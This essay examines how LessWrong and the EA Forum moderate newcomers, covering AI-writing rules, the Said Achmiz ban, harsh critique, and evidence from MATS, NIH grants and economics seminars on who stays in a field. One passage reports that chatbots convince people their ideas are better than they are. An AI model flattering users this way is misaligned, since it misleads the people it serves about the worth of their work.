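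Under rules introduced in March 2026, users must put any text that a language model wrote or substantially edited in a labelled block. They may still use AI for research and light editing. Software rejects a post if the text outside the blocks scores too high on an AI detector, and this now applies to established users too. Newcomers can't avoid rejection by labelling everything, because moderators will probably reject a first post that consists mostly of AI blocks.

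The moderators' main reason is that readers take writing as a statement of what the writer believes. If someone writes that they are confident in a claim, a reader should be able to ask why and get an answer from the person who believes it. This is especially important for alignment plans, since a newcomer who doesn't understand a step can't fix it when a critic finds a flaw.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that he dictates many of his posts, has an AI tidy them up and then edits the result. He thought a label would make readers expect rubbish. The moderators replied that the posts he meant were fine and had scored zero on their detector. But one moderator didn't trust people in general to judge whether they stood behind AI-edited text, and said even users with high karma often got this wrong.

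The EA Forum is more permissive about AI writing. It used to ask people to disclose it, but some who had used AI only for research added needless notices, while others claimed to have substantially edited text they had barely touched. Since July 2026, the forum has run posts through a detector and labelled those that score high enough as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Writers can dispute a label.

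In the discussion *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, one user wanted to leave the matter to votes. The moderators have since explained that they don't rely on votes alone because an AI-written post can look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, and readers have already spent time reading it before they vote.

### How volume changes the right standard

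A LessWrong moderator estimated that the site received about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day and mentioned spending 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming them, or roughly 25 to 75 seconds per post. A user who objected to the 2026 policy counted 507 accepted posts in February. If the moderator's estimate held that month, the site received about two obviously AI-written submissions for every three posts it accepted. Both figures are informal and may describe different periods.

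When a forum receives many more weak posts, the sensible standard for publishing changes, even if moderators judge as well as before. Suppose they publish 90% of good posts and 5% of bad ones. If 100 of each arrive, readers see 90 good posts and 5 bad ones. If the number of bad posts rises to 1,000, readers see 90 good posts and 50 bad ones, so more than a third of what they read is bad. Moderators can lower that share only by spending more time on each post or by rejecting more of the good ones.

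*LW moderation* (2023) says that LessWrong's moderators had often approved weak but sincere posts and then downvoted them, and that they feared this wouldn't work if many more newcomers arrived. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, they compared the site to a university, which has room for beginners but doesn't admit everyone.

Chatbots also persuade people that their ideas are better than they are. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* warns people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help that far more people have been fooled than have discovered anything, and it recommends checks to do first. One reader of such warnings had been developing a theory in the style of early cybernetics, using AI to organise the argument. This person half-decided that the warnings didn't apply and kept working, but with constant dread. None of the experts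 they wrote to replied, and they guessed that the experts were swamped by "loads of nonsense that looks like mine".

A ban on AI writing also has drawbacks. A commenter on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* uses Claude to turn unusual thoughts into ordinary prose. They compared two of their comments in the same discussion. The one written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, and the one written without it had only their own vote. Two comments are weak evidence, but some newcomers clearly have ideas they can't express well alone.

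The user who had counted LessWrong's posts also objected that the rules would send people doing automated alignment research elsewhere. A moderator answered that language models couldn't yet do such research cheaply enough to justify the effort of sorting through the bad posts. This judgement was about the models of early 2026 and gets weaker as models improve.

### People who learned to keep quiet

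After Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in 2022, Christiano posted a long list of his disagreements. A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment commented that they had privately written a similar list, which shared 11 points with Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why they had kept it private. The student said the main reason was that turning the notes into a post would take a lot of work. They also feared that readers would treat it as the "ramblings of a self-impressed newcomer", which could damage their reputation just as they were starting a career.

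Others blamed Yudkowsky more directly. One wrote that when a respected figure calls everyone else's plans useless, most people conclude that they should stop proposing plans, even if they think they have a solution. Another said they would never post their questions on LessWrong, because Yudkowsky or someone who had learned from his example would dismiss them. Yudkowsky worried that people were expecting hostility from others besides him. But one commenter would have taken a plan to Yudkowsky first, because they thought a person who makes no attempt to seem polite or professional is easier to trust.

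Everyone in that discussion had eventually spoken up, so we can't use it to estimate how many people stayed silent. The field lost little from the student's silence because Christiano made most of the same points, but it would have lost more if the student's objections had been unusual.

Some newcomers tried to post and gave up. One wanted to publish a proposed measure of alignment on LessWrong. By their account, though the moderators may remember it differently, they heard first that it was too simple and then, after they had added detail, that it was too complex. A moderator told them of a policy of not reading such posts closely enough to judge them. The newcomer emailed the team, then raised the matter in an open thread, and the moderators banned them. When they told this story on the EA Forum, a reader said in a few sentences that the original post was scattered and very hard to follow.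 The newcomer thanked the reader and said they would have simplified it if they had received that feedback.

Another person almost stopped writing on LessWrong because of anonymous downvotes on articles that had taken days to write. They suggested that the site ask people why they downvote. Someone replied that people would then hardly downvote anything, which would make good posts harder to find. The replier also recommended shorter posts, since a downvote on a 40-minute article could be about anything in it.

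### The argument over Socrates

In his 2023 essay "Killing Socrates", the LessWrong writer Duncan Sabien argued that someone who only asks questions can win any argument, because they never have to defend a position, while the other person has to keep defining terms and finding examples. A forum benefits from one or two such critics, he wrote, but if many people imitate them, those who do the harder work of writing posts will leave.

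Sabien was building on a comment by another user, Vaniver, who had asked writers what would persuade them to post more on LessWrong. They said that harsh comments were a huge drawback, and they complained most often about a critic who didn't write posts.

Readers disagreed about the lesson. One said they had usually kept quiet about flaws out of politeness and would now try to be more like Socrates. Another, who grew up under socialism, remembered people in power demanding "constructive criticism" to silence complaints. A third asked whether writers had left because of one critic or the critical culture he represented, since removing him would change little if the culture was the cause.

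Somebody else had checked another user's claims about worker cooperatives and asked whether their own comments were part of the problem. They were told this was healthy scepticism, because they had asked where particular numbers came from and then looked up some of the evidence themselves. A newcomer can respond to a question like that, and the critic has already done some of the checking.

### The ban on Said Achmiz

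The critic was Achmiz, who thinks commenters should question a new idea's assumptions immediately. In August 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, banned him for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka says he had spent about 100 hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented. He fears that people on the site might sneer at everything without saying what is wrong with it, or that they might praise one another and keep all criticism private, as on LinkedIn. He credits Achmiz with protecting the site from becoming like LinkedIn but thinks he pushed it towards sneering.

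Habryka's main argument is that critical comments take more effort to answer than to write. He guesses that a good answer takes about five times as long, so a critic who writes for an hour a day could use up five hours of other people's time. A writer who stops replying may also look evasive, while the critic can stop at any time. Achmiz had defended the expectation that writers reply, saying that readers should regard a writer who doesn't answer a simple request for clarification as ignorant.

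Habryka also thinks that by about the third reply in a thread, a few very active users cast nearly all the votes, so a writer may mistake their opinion for the whole site's. He wasn't certain, because votes are anonymous even to him. The moderators had already tried issuing warnings, letting established writers block people from their own posts, and imposing a three-month limit of three comments per post per week.

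In *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 posts on the site argued that a forum can make people get their arguments right only if commenters point out whatever is wrong. The friend noted that the people whose complaints Habryka quoted didn't say the critics were mistaken. When Achmiz once helped the friend revise a confusing passage, he kept saying it was still unclear until the friend cut a favourite analogy, whereas a more tactful reader would have given in. The friend also thought it was enough to block Achmiz from individual writers' posts rather than ban him from everyone's.

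Achmiz proposed other remedies, including a way to ignore particular users and separate sections with different standards of rigour. He also disputed that leading writers avoided the site because of him. Habryka found a comment in which Sabien said he had kept one of his essays off the site for that reason. Raymond Arnold, another moderator, had earlier recalled seven complaints from established users, one of whom had left.

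Most of this evidence is about established writers. Newcomers are in a weaker position, because they don't have enough karma to block anyone and can't easily tell one persistent critic's view from general opinion. But a newcomer with a vague plan also has the most to gain from being asked for an example. Arnold thought Achmiz's first couple of comments on a post were usually worthwhile and that the long arguments afterwards did the harm. As a compromise, a moderator could welcome a critic's first questions to a newcomer and step in if the critic keeps asking for more without explaining what is wrong.

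### Remedies the forums have tried

Forums have also tried to give newcomers safer places to start. None of these remedies has the kind of evidence that exists for Wikipedia's Teahouse.

| Remedy | Cost to moderators | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Threads for basic questions | Low, if volunteers answer | People use them, but that doesn't show who stays |
| Threads for untested ideas | Low, apart from discouraging ridicule | One host said an earlier thread was well received |
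| Short-form posts | Very low | No comparison with full posts; few people may reply |
| Private feedback on drafts | High, because someone reads each draft | Mentored questions on Stack Overflow scored higher |
| Draft amnesty on the EA Forum | An event to run, and many rough posts at once | A user named it among the things that encourage imperfect posts |
| Templates that name a known objection | Hours to write, then a minute or two per use | Wording mattered in Wikipedia's warnings; untested for alignment plans |

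LessWrong's moderators set a much lower bar for open threads, where a newcomer can describe an idea in a few sentences and ask whether the site already has anything on it. Open threads are probably the best place for most first proposals, as long as someone answers, because a reader can point out that a plan is familiar before the newcomer has written 5,000 words about it.

A thread's name may affect who uses it. In the 2022 discussion, one commenter wanted a place for "dumb" solutions, arguing that people who already think their ideas are rubbish will only post them somewhere that openly accepts rubbish. Another commenter refused to call sincere thinking dumb. The name "Untested ideas" would probably suit both of them.

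Newcomers need private feedback on drafts more than established users do, but have a harder time getting it. In 2023, only LessWrong users with at least 100 karma could ask the site's staff for comments on a draft, and they usually heard back within a day or two. A newcomer had to ask a friend or find a chat server instead. Forums could offer the service to a few first-time posters a week, which would limit the staff's workload.

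Templates are the cheapest way to give a reason, but the ones moderators use often name the wrong kind of reason. One rejection notice on LessWrong said that the post was below the standard for AI content and might have come from a language model. It recommended a short piece built around the strongest argument, which is good advice, but it didn't identify a flaw in the plan. A template for a common proposal could do that:

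> Your plan depends on people noticing when the AI's answers are wrong. The linked page explains why that may fail. I have only skimmed your post. If one of your steps avoids this problem, please reply with that step in under 100 words.

The 100-word limit keeps the moderator's work small if the newcomer does have an answer.

### Steps for one new proposal

1. **Find the main claim.** Spend up to five minutes. If you can't find it, return the post and ask for three sentences giving the plan, the problem it addresses and the strongest reason to think it works.
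2. **Check who wrote the text.** If it looks AI-written, ask for the same three sentences in the newcomer's own words, and don't mind bad grammar.
3. **Look for a known objection.** If one seems to apply, name the step that fails, link to an explanation and say how carefully you read the post.
4. **Choose a place.** A clear plan that answers the usual objections can go up as a post. Send a sincere but familiar one to an open thread, where somebody can discuss it.
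5. **Allow one reply.** Judge it against the fault you named. If you raise a different fault, admit that it is new, so that the newcomer doesn't think you are changing the standard.
6. **Get a first comment on anything you publish.** Write it yourself or ask someone who knows the subject. It should contain a question or an objection the newcomer can answer.
7. **Watch the discussion.** Remove insults, leave blunt objections alone, and tell the newcomer that they don't have to answer everyone.
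8. **End clearly.** If the answer is no, say so, say what would change your mind, and name another moderator who can review the decision.

If a dozen proposals arrive in a day, spending five minutes on each takes an hour. If three of the newcomers reply and answering each one takes another ten minutes, the total is an hour and a half, at least six times as long as the skimming the LessWrong moderator described. A forum that doesn't have time for this could skim everything and choose one rejected post a day at random for the full procedure. After a few months, the moderators would have some idea of how many good proposals they were turning away.

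## Whether harsh critique selects for thick skin

A defender of harsh replies can accept that they drive newcomers away and still argue that the right people stay. On this view, anyone who gives up after an insult would have given up anyway at the first serious failure. Retention studies can't test this, because they count the people who left without measuring what those people could have done. The argument depends on how closely tolerance for criticism correlates with research ability, and on whether critics can recognise ability in somebody's early work.

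### A model with two traits

Suppose 1,000 newcomers vary in ability and tolerance for criticism. Both traits follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harsh replies drive away the 500 least tolerant people. The ability of those who remain depends on the correlation between the traits, ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

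The 500 people who stay have an average tolerance of √(2/π), or about 0.80. A person's expected ability is ρ times their tolerance, so the average ability of those who stay is

0.80 × ρ

The 20 ablest newcomers are the top 2%, and their average ability is about 2.42. Among people with ability a, tolerance has an average of ρa and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The chance that such a person falls in the less tolerant half, and so leaves, is

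Φ(−ρa / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If the traits are independent, this is Φ(0), or 50%, so about 10 of the 20 leave and average ability doesn't change. If ρ is 0.3, it is Φ(−0.76), or about 22%. Then 4 or 5 of the 20 leave, and average ability rises by 0.24 standard deviations.

Losing half of all newcomers is an extreme assumption. In the earlier calculation, harsh replies drove away 15 of 100 newcomers, so the last column shows what happens if only the least tolerant 15% leave.

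| Correlation | Change in average ability if half leave | How many of the 20 ablest go if half leave | How many of the 20 ablest go if 15% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.08 | 12 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.08 | +0.06 | 8 or 9 | 2 |
| 0.3 | +0.24 | 4 or 5 | Fewer than 1 |
| 0.5 | +0.40 | About 2 | Almost none |

A higher average doesn't mean the field is better off, because driving people away never adds an able person. It helps only if something else is scarce, such as mentors. Suppose only 100 newcomers, chosen at random, can have a mentor. If nobody leaves, about 2 of the 20 ablest get one. If half leave first, about 2 still do when ability and thick skin are independent, and about 3 do when their correlation is 0.3. So harsh replies could help a field that is short of mentors, but only if the correlation is fairly high.

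Nobody has measured how thick skin relates to mental ability among people new to alignment. For people in general, Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, combined hundreds of samples and found that mental ability correlates 0.08 with stress tolerance and −0.08 with neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. If 0.08 is about right, harsh replies drive away able people almost as fast as turning newcomers away at random would. Some related traits correlate more strongly with mental ability, at 0.25 for self-esteem and −0.29 for having an uneven temper, so it would be optimistic but not absurd for a defender of harshness to assume 0.3.

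The correlation could also be negative. Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, studied 11,258 cadets entering the US Military Academy at West Point and found that the cleverer ones had slightly less grit, meaning persistence towards long-term goals. Selection alone can produce this pattern. If a school admits people who are either very clever or very determined, its cleverest students will tend to be less determined than the rest. People who reach alignment through a competitive fellowship or a demanding degree may show the same pattern.

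### Whether critics can recognise ability early

A critic might answer that they are harsh about bad plans, and so select for good judgement rather than thick skin. The same formulas apply, but ρ is now the correlation between the critic's opinion of a newcomer's plan and the newcomer's ability. If ρ is 0.5, discouraging the half of newcomers whose plans look worse would lose about 2 of the 20 ablest.

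The closest data from alignment are in MATS (2026), an analysis of applications and results across several rounds of the fellowship. Reviewers score a research plan that fellows write during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares these scores with mentors' ratings of the same fellows and with what the fellows later published. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examines whether mentors' ratings can be predicted from information available before the programme, such as education, a coding test and, in two rounds, reviewers' opinions of the applicant's research record.

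| Round | Plan score and mentor rating (correlation) | Plan score and number of publications (correlation) | Share of variation in mentor ratings explained by the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.23 (72 fellows) | 0.03 | 8% (57 fellows) |
| 8 | 0.11 (98 fellows) | −0.04 | 34% (67 fellows) |
| 9 | 0.06 (86 fellows) | 0.04 | 26% (55 fellows) |

Taken at face value, correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 mean that these reviewers could hardly tell who would do well. Discouraging the lower-scoring half of the 1,000 newcomers would lose about 6, 8 and 9 of the 20 most able, respectively. The application features appear to predict better, but this is partly due to chance. The analysis of the two later rounds used at least seven features, and in samples this small, seven sets of random numbers would on average appear to explain 11–13% of the variation in the ratings.

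One good reason not to take the correlations at face value is restricted range. About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in the summer 2026 round. If earlier rounds were similarly selective, all the fellows in the table had already been chosen over most other applicants, and people who are all good are hard to rank. If reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.5 with ability among all applicants, and MATS had picked exactly the most able 5%, the correlation among those fellows would be only about 0.21. MATS can't pick that accurately, so the real shrinkage is probably smaller, but reviewers may be considerably better at judging a mixed group of newcomers than the table suggests.

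Restricted range also complicates what the analysis calls the "CodeSignal paradox". Applicants with high scores on CodeSignal's coding test were much more likely to get in, but among those who got in, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. The test may be useless, or it may have been useful for screening out people who couldn't code.

The outcomes are noisy as well. Mentors rate fellows on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the four ratings mostly rise and fall together. This suggests a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every rating. Publications depend on the project and on how much time has passed. If only half the variation in each of the plan scores and mentor ratings reflected real differences between fellows, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. The apparent decline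 from 0.23 to 0.06 may also be chance, since with 72 fellows the first figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.44.

It is also unclear who produced the analysis and whether MATS endorses it. The overview has no named author, only a note that it was generated on 10 May 2026. It mentions "project memory", which suggests that an AI system did much of the work. According to the text, the application explains under 25% of mentor ratings in every round, but two of the three figures in its table are higher. The results are worth knowing because nobody else has published anything similar, but someone with access to the data needs to check them.

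Another MATS test is closer to what a critic does. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 applicants who had to evaluate an imaginary research direction. In a random pairing of an applicant whom mentors wanted with one whom they didn't, the wanted applicant had the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This only shows that scores were related to mentors' preferences, since none of the applicants had done the programme yet. MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools on the test, and their average score was about as high as that of the applicants whom graders placed in the top category. Now that newcomers can use AI tools, a fluent first plan is poor evidence of ability, and a clumsy one may at least be their own work.

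Employers also find ability hard to judge. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described research taste, the ability to pick promising directions, as essential and elusive. Some thought a three-month project was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. They relied most on having worked with someone directly or on a reference from a person they trusted, both of which provide far more evidence than a critic gets from reading one forum post.

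Reviewers judge finished work more accurately. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) reports correlations of 0.58 in 2017 and 0.47 in 2020 between reviewers' scores and a paper's later citations at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. These correlations somewhat overstate the reviewers' accuracy, because acceptance brings a paper more readers. A completed paper also contains results, which a newcomer's plan doesn't.

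The MATS analysis sensibly concludes that selectors should hope to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but not expect to rank the good ones precisely. A critic can follow this by being confident that a plan fails without predicting what its author might do in five years.

### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

A study of grants gives some support to the defence of harshness. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) followed junior scientists who had applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 for grants averaging $1.3 million over five years. The NIH largely funds applicants who score above a cutoff. Those just above and just below it are about equally good, so comparing them comes close to an experiment. The researchers found 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses, who looked alike beforehand on everything they measured.

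A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years by about 13 percentage points. But those who stayed published about as many papers as the winners who stayed, and in the first five years 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

Rejection could have produced this result by removing the weaker scientists, as defenders of harshness argue. To test this, Wang, Jones and Wang removed narrow winners from the comparison until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed the winners who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, which made the remaining winners look as good as possible. The near-miss group still had the higher hit rate. The scientists who stayed in the two groups had also looked similar before the decision. Attrition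 may explain part of the difference, but the setback itself seems to have improved people's work. The evidence is weaker for the number of hits per person, because that difference was no longer statistically significant after the same removal, perhaps due to the smaller sample.

Whether the setback was good for science as a whole is a separate matter. If rejection drives away a share L of the people who would otherwise have stayed, and makes the rest better by a proportion G, the group's total output rises only if

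(1 − L) × (1 + G) > 1

The near-miss group's hit rate was about 21% higher than the narrow winners', enough to make up for having up to 17% fewer active researchers. Out of every 100 applicants, about 12 fewer stayed active in the near-miss group. If 90 of every 100 narrow winners stayed active, the near-miss group had 13% fewer active researchers but more hits in total. If only 60 stayed, it had 20% fewer researchers and fewer hits in total. In the model where half of all newcomers leave and the traits are independent, those who stay would have to become twice as productive to make up for the loss.

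A grant rejection is also a mild setback. These applicants had years of training and had narrowly missed funding, so they had good reason to try again. The panel turned down their proposals without telling them they didn't belong in science. The study is therefore much better evidence for plainly rejecting proposals from people with a track record than for treating newcomers with contempt.

According to *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process*, papers that had been online for more than three months before the ICLR deadline got higher scores and were more likely to be accepted than newer ones. Other conferences had probably rejected many of these older papers. Researchers may have improved them after the rejection, or they may have resubmitted only the good ones.

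Other evidence points the opposite way. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a funding competition in which applicants just above the cutoff later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below it, partly because the losers stopped applying. At the NIH, by contrast, the difference in funding had vanished by the second five years. So a near miss can become a lasting disadvantage if people respond by not trying again.

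### Hostile reviews and seminars

Research on the tone of criticism in science is weaker, because it relies on surveys and observation. Silbiger and Stubler (2019), in *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM*, surveyed 1,106 scientists in 46 countries. They defined a review as unprofessional if it was cruel, attacked the author, relied on personal opinion instead of evidence, or lacked constructive criticism. They wanted respondents to leave out reviews that were only frank or severe, so their category is close to harsh critique, as distinct from blunt feedback.

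Of the respondents, 58% had received at least one unprofessional review. Men and women, white or not, were about equally likely to have received one, but they reported very different effects. After such a review, the estimated chance of reporting no doubt about one's scientific ability was 40% for white men, 30% for men of colour, 23% for women of colour and 20% for white women. The researchers grouped non-binary people with women. Women of colour were the most likely to report that such reviews had greatly delayed their careers, with an estimated chance of 20%.

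If these answers are accurate, tolerance for harsh critique differs between groups, and a field that relies on it would lose more women than men even if critics treated everyone alike. The survey can't show how many able people left, because respondents described their own feelings and Silbiger and Stubler didn't collect publication records. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also had to give their race and gender before describing the reviews, which the researchers admit could have influenced their answers.

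Critics don't always treat everyone alike. For *Gender and the Dynamics of Economics Seminars* (Dupas, Modestino and colleagues, 2022), volunteers recorded every question at 460 economics talks. Audiences asked women 3.8 (12%) more questions per talk than men. The difference was 2.4 questions after adjusting for factors such as the topic and the audience. The volunteers were also more likely to rate questions to women as patronising or hostile.

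In *Madam Speaker*, Simonsohn (2021) drew a different conclusion from an earlier version of the study. Most of the gap in questions between men and women arose because men were two to three times as likely to get very few questions, which he would not want for his own talks. Women got only about 0.1 more hostile questions per talk, and he thought chance could explain this, since the researchers had measured several kinds of question and most showed no clear difference. One of the researchers replied that they had claimed only that audiences weren't blind to gender and had taken no position on how many questions are best.

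The published version answers part of this objection. In *Gender Differences in Economics Seminars*, Dupas, Handlan and colleagues (2026) used both software and human judges to analyse audio from thousands of talks. They again found that audiences interrupted women more than men, including in a negative tone or mid-sentence. Simonsohn's point about quantity is still useful in alignment, where a newcomer may suffer more from getting no questions than from getting thirty.

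An American Economic Association survey cited by Dupas and colleagues suggests that counting departures misses some of the loss, because economists who stay in the profession also withhold ideas. In the survey, 47% of the women and 24% of the men had at some point kept a question or idea to themselves at work to avoid harassment, discrimination or disrespect. Interviews with leading departments suggest that seminars are less aggressive where women do relatively well, although these departments probably differ in other ways too.

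Even rejection without contempt, such as a score below a cutoff, can filter people unevenly. Buser and Yuan (2019), in *Do Women Give Up Competing More Easily?*, found that girls who failed to reach the second round of the Dutch Math Olympiad were less likely to compete again a year later, while boys were not. A mentor who stops insulting people but still rejects their ideas may therefore lose some able people, and should tell those worth encouraging to try again.

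### Resilience as part of ability

Defenders of harshness can object that the model shouldn't separate talent from resilience. Alignment researchers may work for years without knowing whether they are making progress, and a brilliant person who quits after six months contributes very little. After running Refine, Shimi similarly wished he had put more weight on tolerance for the strain of independent research.

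The model can include this if "ability" means everything that makes someone productive over a career. If tolerance for criticism accounts for a quarter of the differences in ability between people, the correlation between the two is 0.5. At that correlation, the table shows harsh replies driving away only about 2 of the 20 best newcomers, even if half of all newcomers leave. The argument for resilience is therefore a claim that the correlation is high, and its strength depends on evidence that persistence matters this much.

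The evidence that grit predicts success is mixed. *The grit effect* found that grittier soldiers were more likely to finish a 24-day selection course for US Army special forces, from which about half the candidates withdraw voluntarily. Duckworth and colleagues found that mental ability best predicted cadets' grades, while other traits better predicted some other kinds of success. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* cites meta-analyses in which grit is only weakly associated with achievement in general. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* reports that, in a broad sample of German workers, grit's link with income and job prestige was about a third as strong as mental ability's, but its link with working overtime was stronger. Grit might matter more in a small, demanding field than among workers in general.

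Persisting with a hard problem is also different from tolerating contempt. A mathematician may happily spend three years failing at the same proof and still not want to spend time with people who sneer. Turner lost his excitement for alignment theory after one bad conversation with Soares, but he finished his doctorate and kept doing research. Harsh replies would be a good test of persistence only if the people who tolerate contempt were also the people who persist with hard problems, and nobody has checked whether they are. A mentor can test persistence directly by giving a newcomer a blunt, specific objection and seeing whether they come back with a better version of their idea.

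Criticism might also build resilience in people who lack it. The near-miss study gives some reason to think so, and MATS found that repeat applicants did better than first-time applicants, mostly by getting through the early stages. The analysis couldn't show whether they had improved or whether only the stronger ones had tried again. Either way, people can learn from criticism only while they stay, so manageable objections every week give a newcomer more chances to get used to criticism than an insult that drives them away.

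### Selection for agreement

Newcomers without thick skin can still avoid harsh replies by proposing ideas the critics already like. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a community with no room for clumsy, badly justified ideas selects for the people most willing to defer. Neal had worried that repeated dismissals would teach newcomers to accept them. On the commenter's account, a community can become more deferential without anyone changing their mind, because the people who would have disagreed have left.

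Harsh critique can drive out a larger share of newcomers with unconventional plans even if everybody is equally tolerant of it. Suppose that 20 of 100 newcomers have unconventional plans, and that each harsh reply gives its recipient a 15% chance of leaving. In a year, the conventional newcomers get two harsh replies each and the unconventional ones get four. About 58 of the 80 conventional newcomers stay, but only 10 of the 20 unconventional ones do, so the unconventional share falls from 20% to about 15%. After three years at the same rate, it is below 9%.

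Ordinary selection has a similar effect without any harshness. A person with no technical background who was considering applying to MATS wrote that most mentors seemed to want help testing a specific hypothesis. They had hoped for a mentor who would let them think, write and be challenged until they had a thesis worth pursuing, and were unsure about applying. In the same discussion, a mentor said that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that others can easily judge, even when the mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. The mentor had begun choosing people who would be happy to do that.

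Harsh critique can also keep the wrong people by retaining those who ignore every objection. They have very thick skin, and will go on posting the same plan long after a more careful newcomer has taken the criticism seriously and left. People who defer and people who don't listen may therefore both be more common among those who stay than among those who arrived. Mentors' ratings could easily miss the people who defer, because a mentor who had driven away everyone who disagreed would probably think highly of those who were left.
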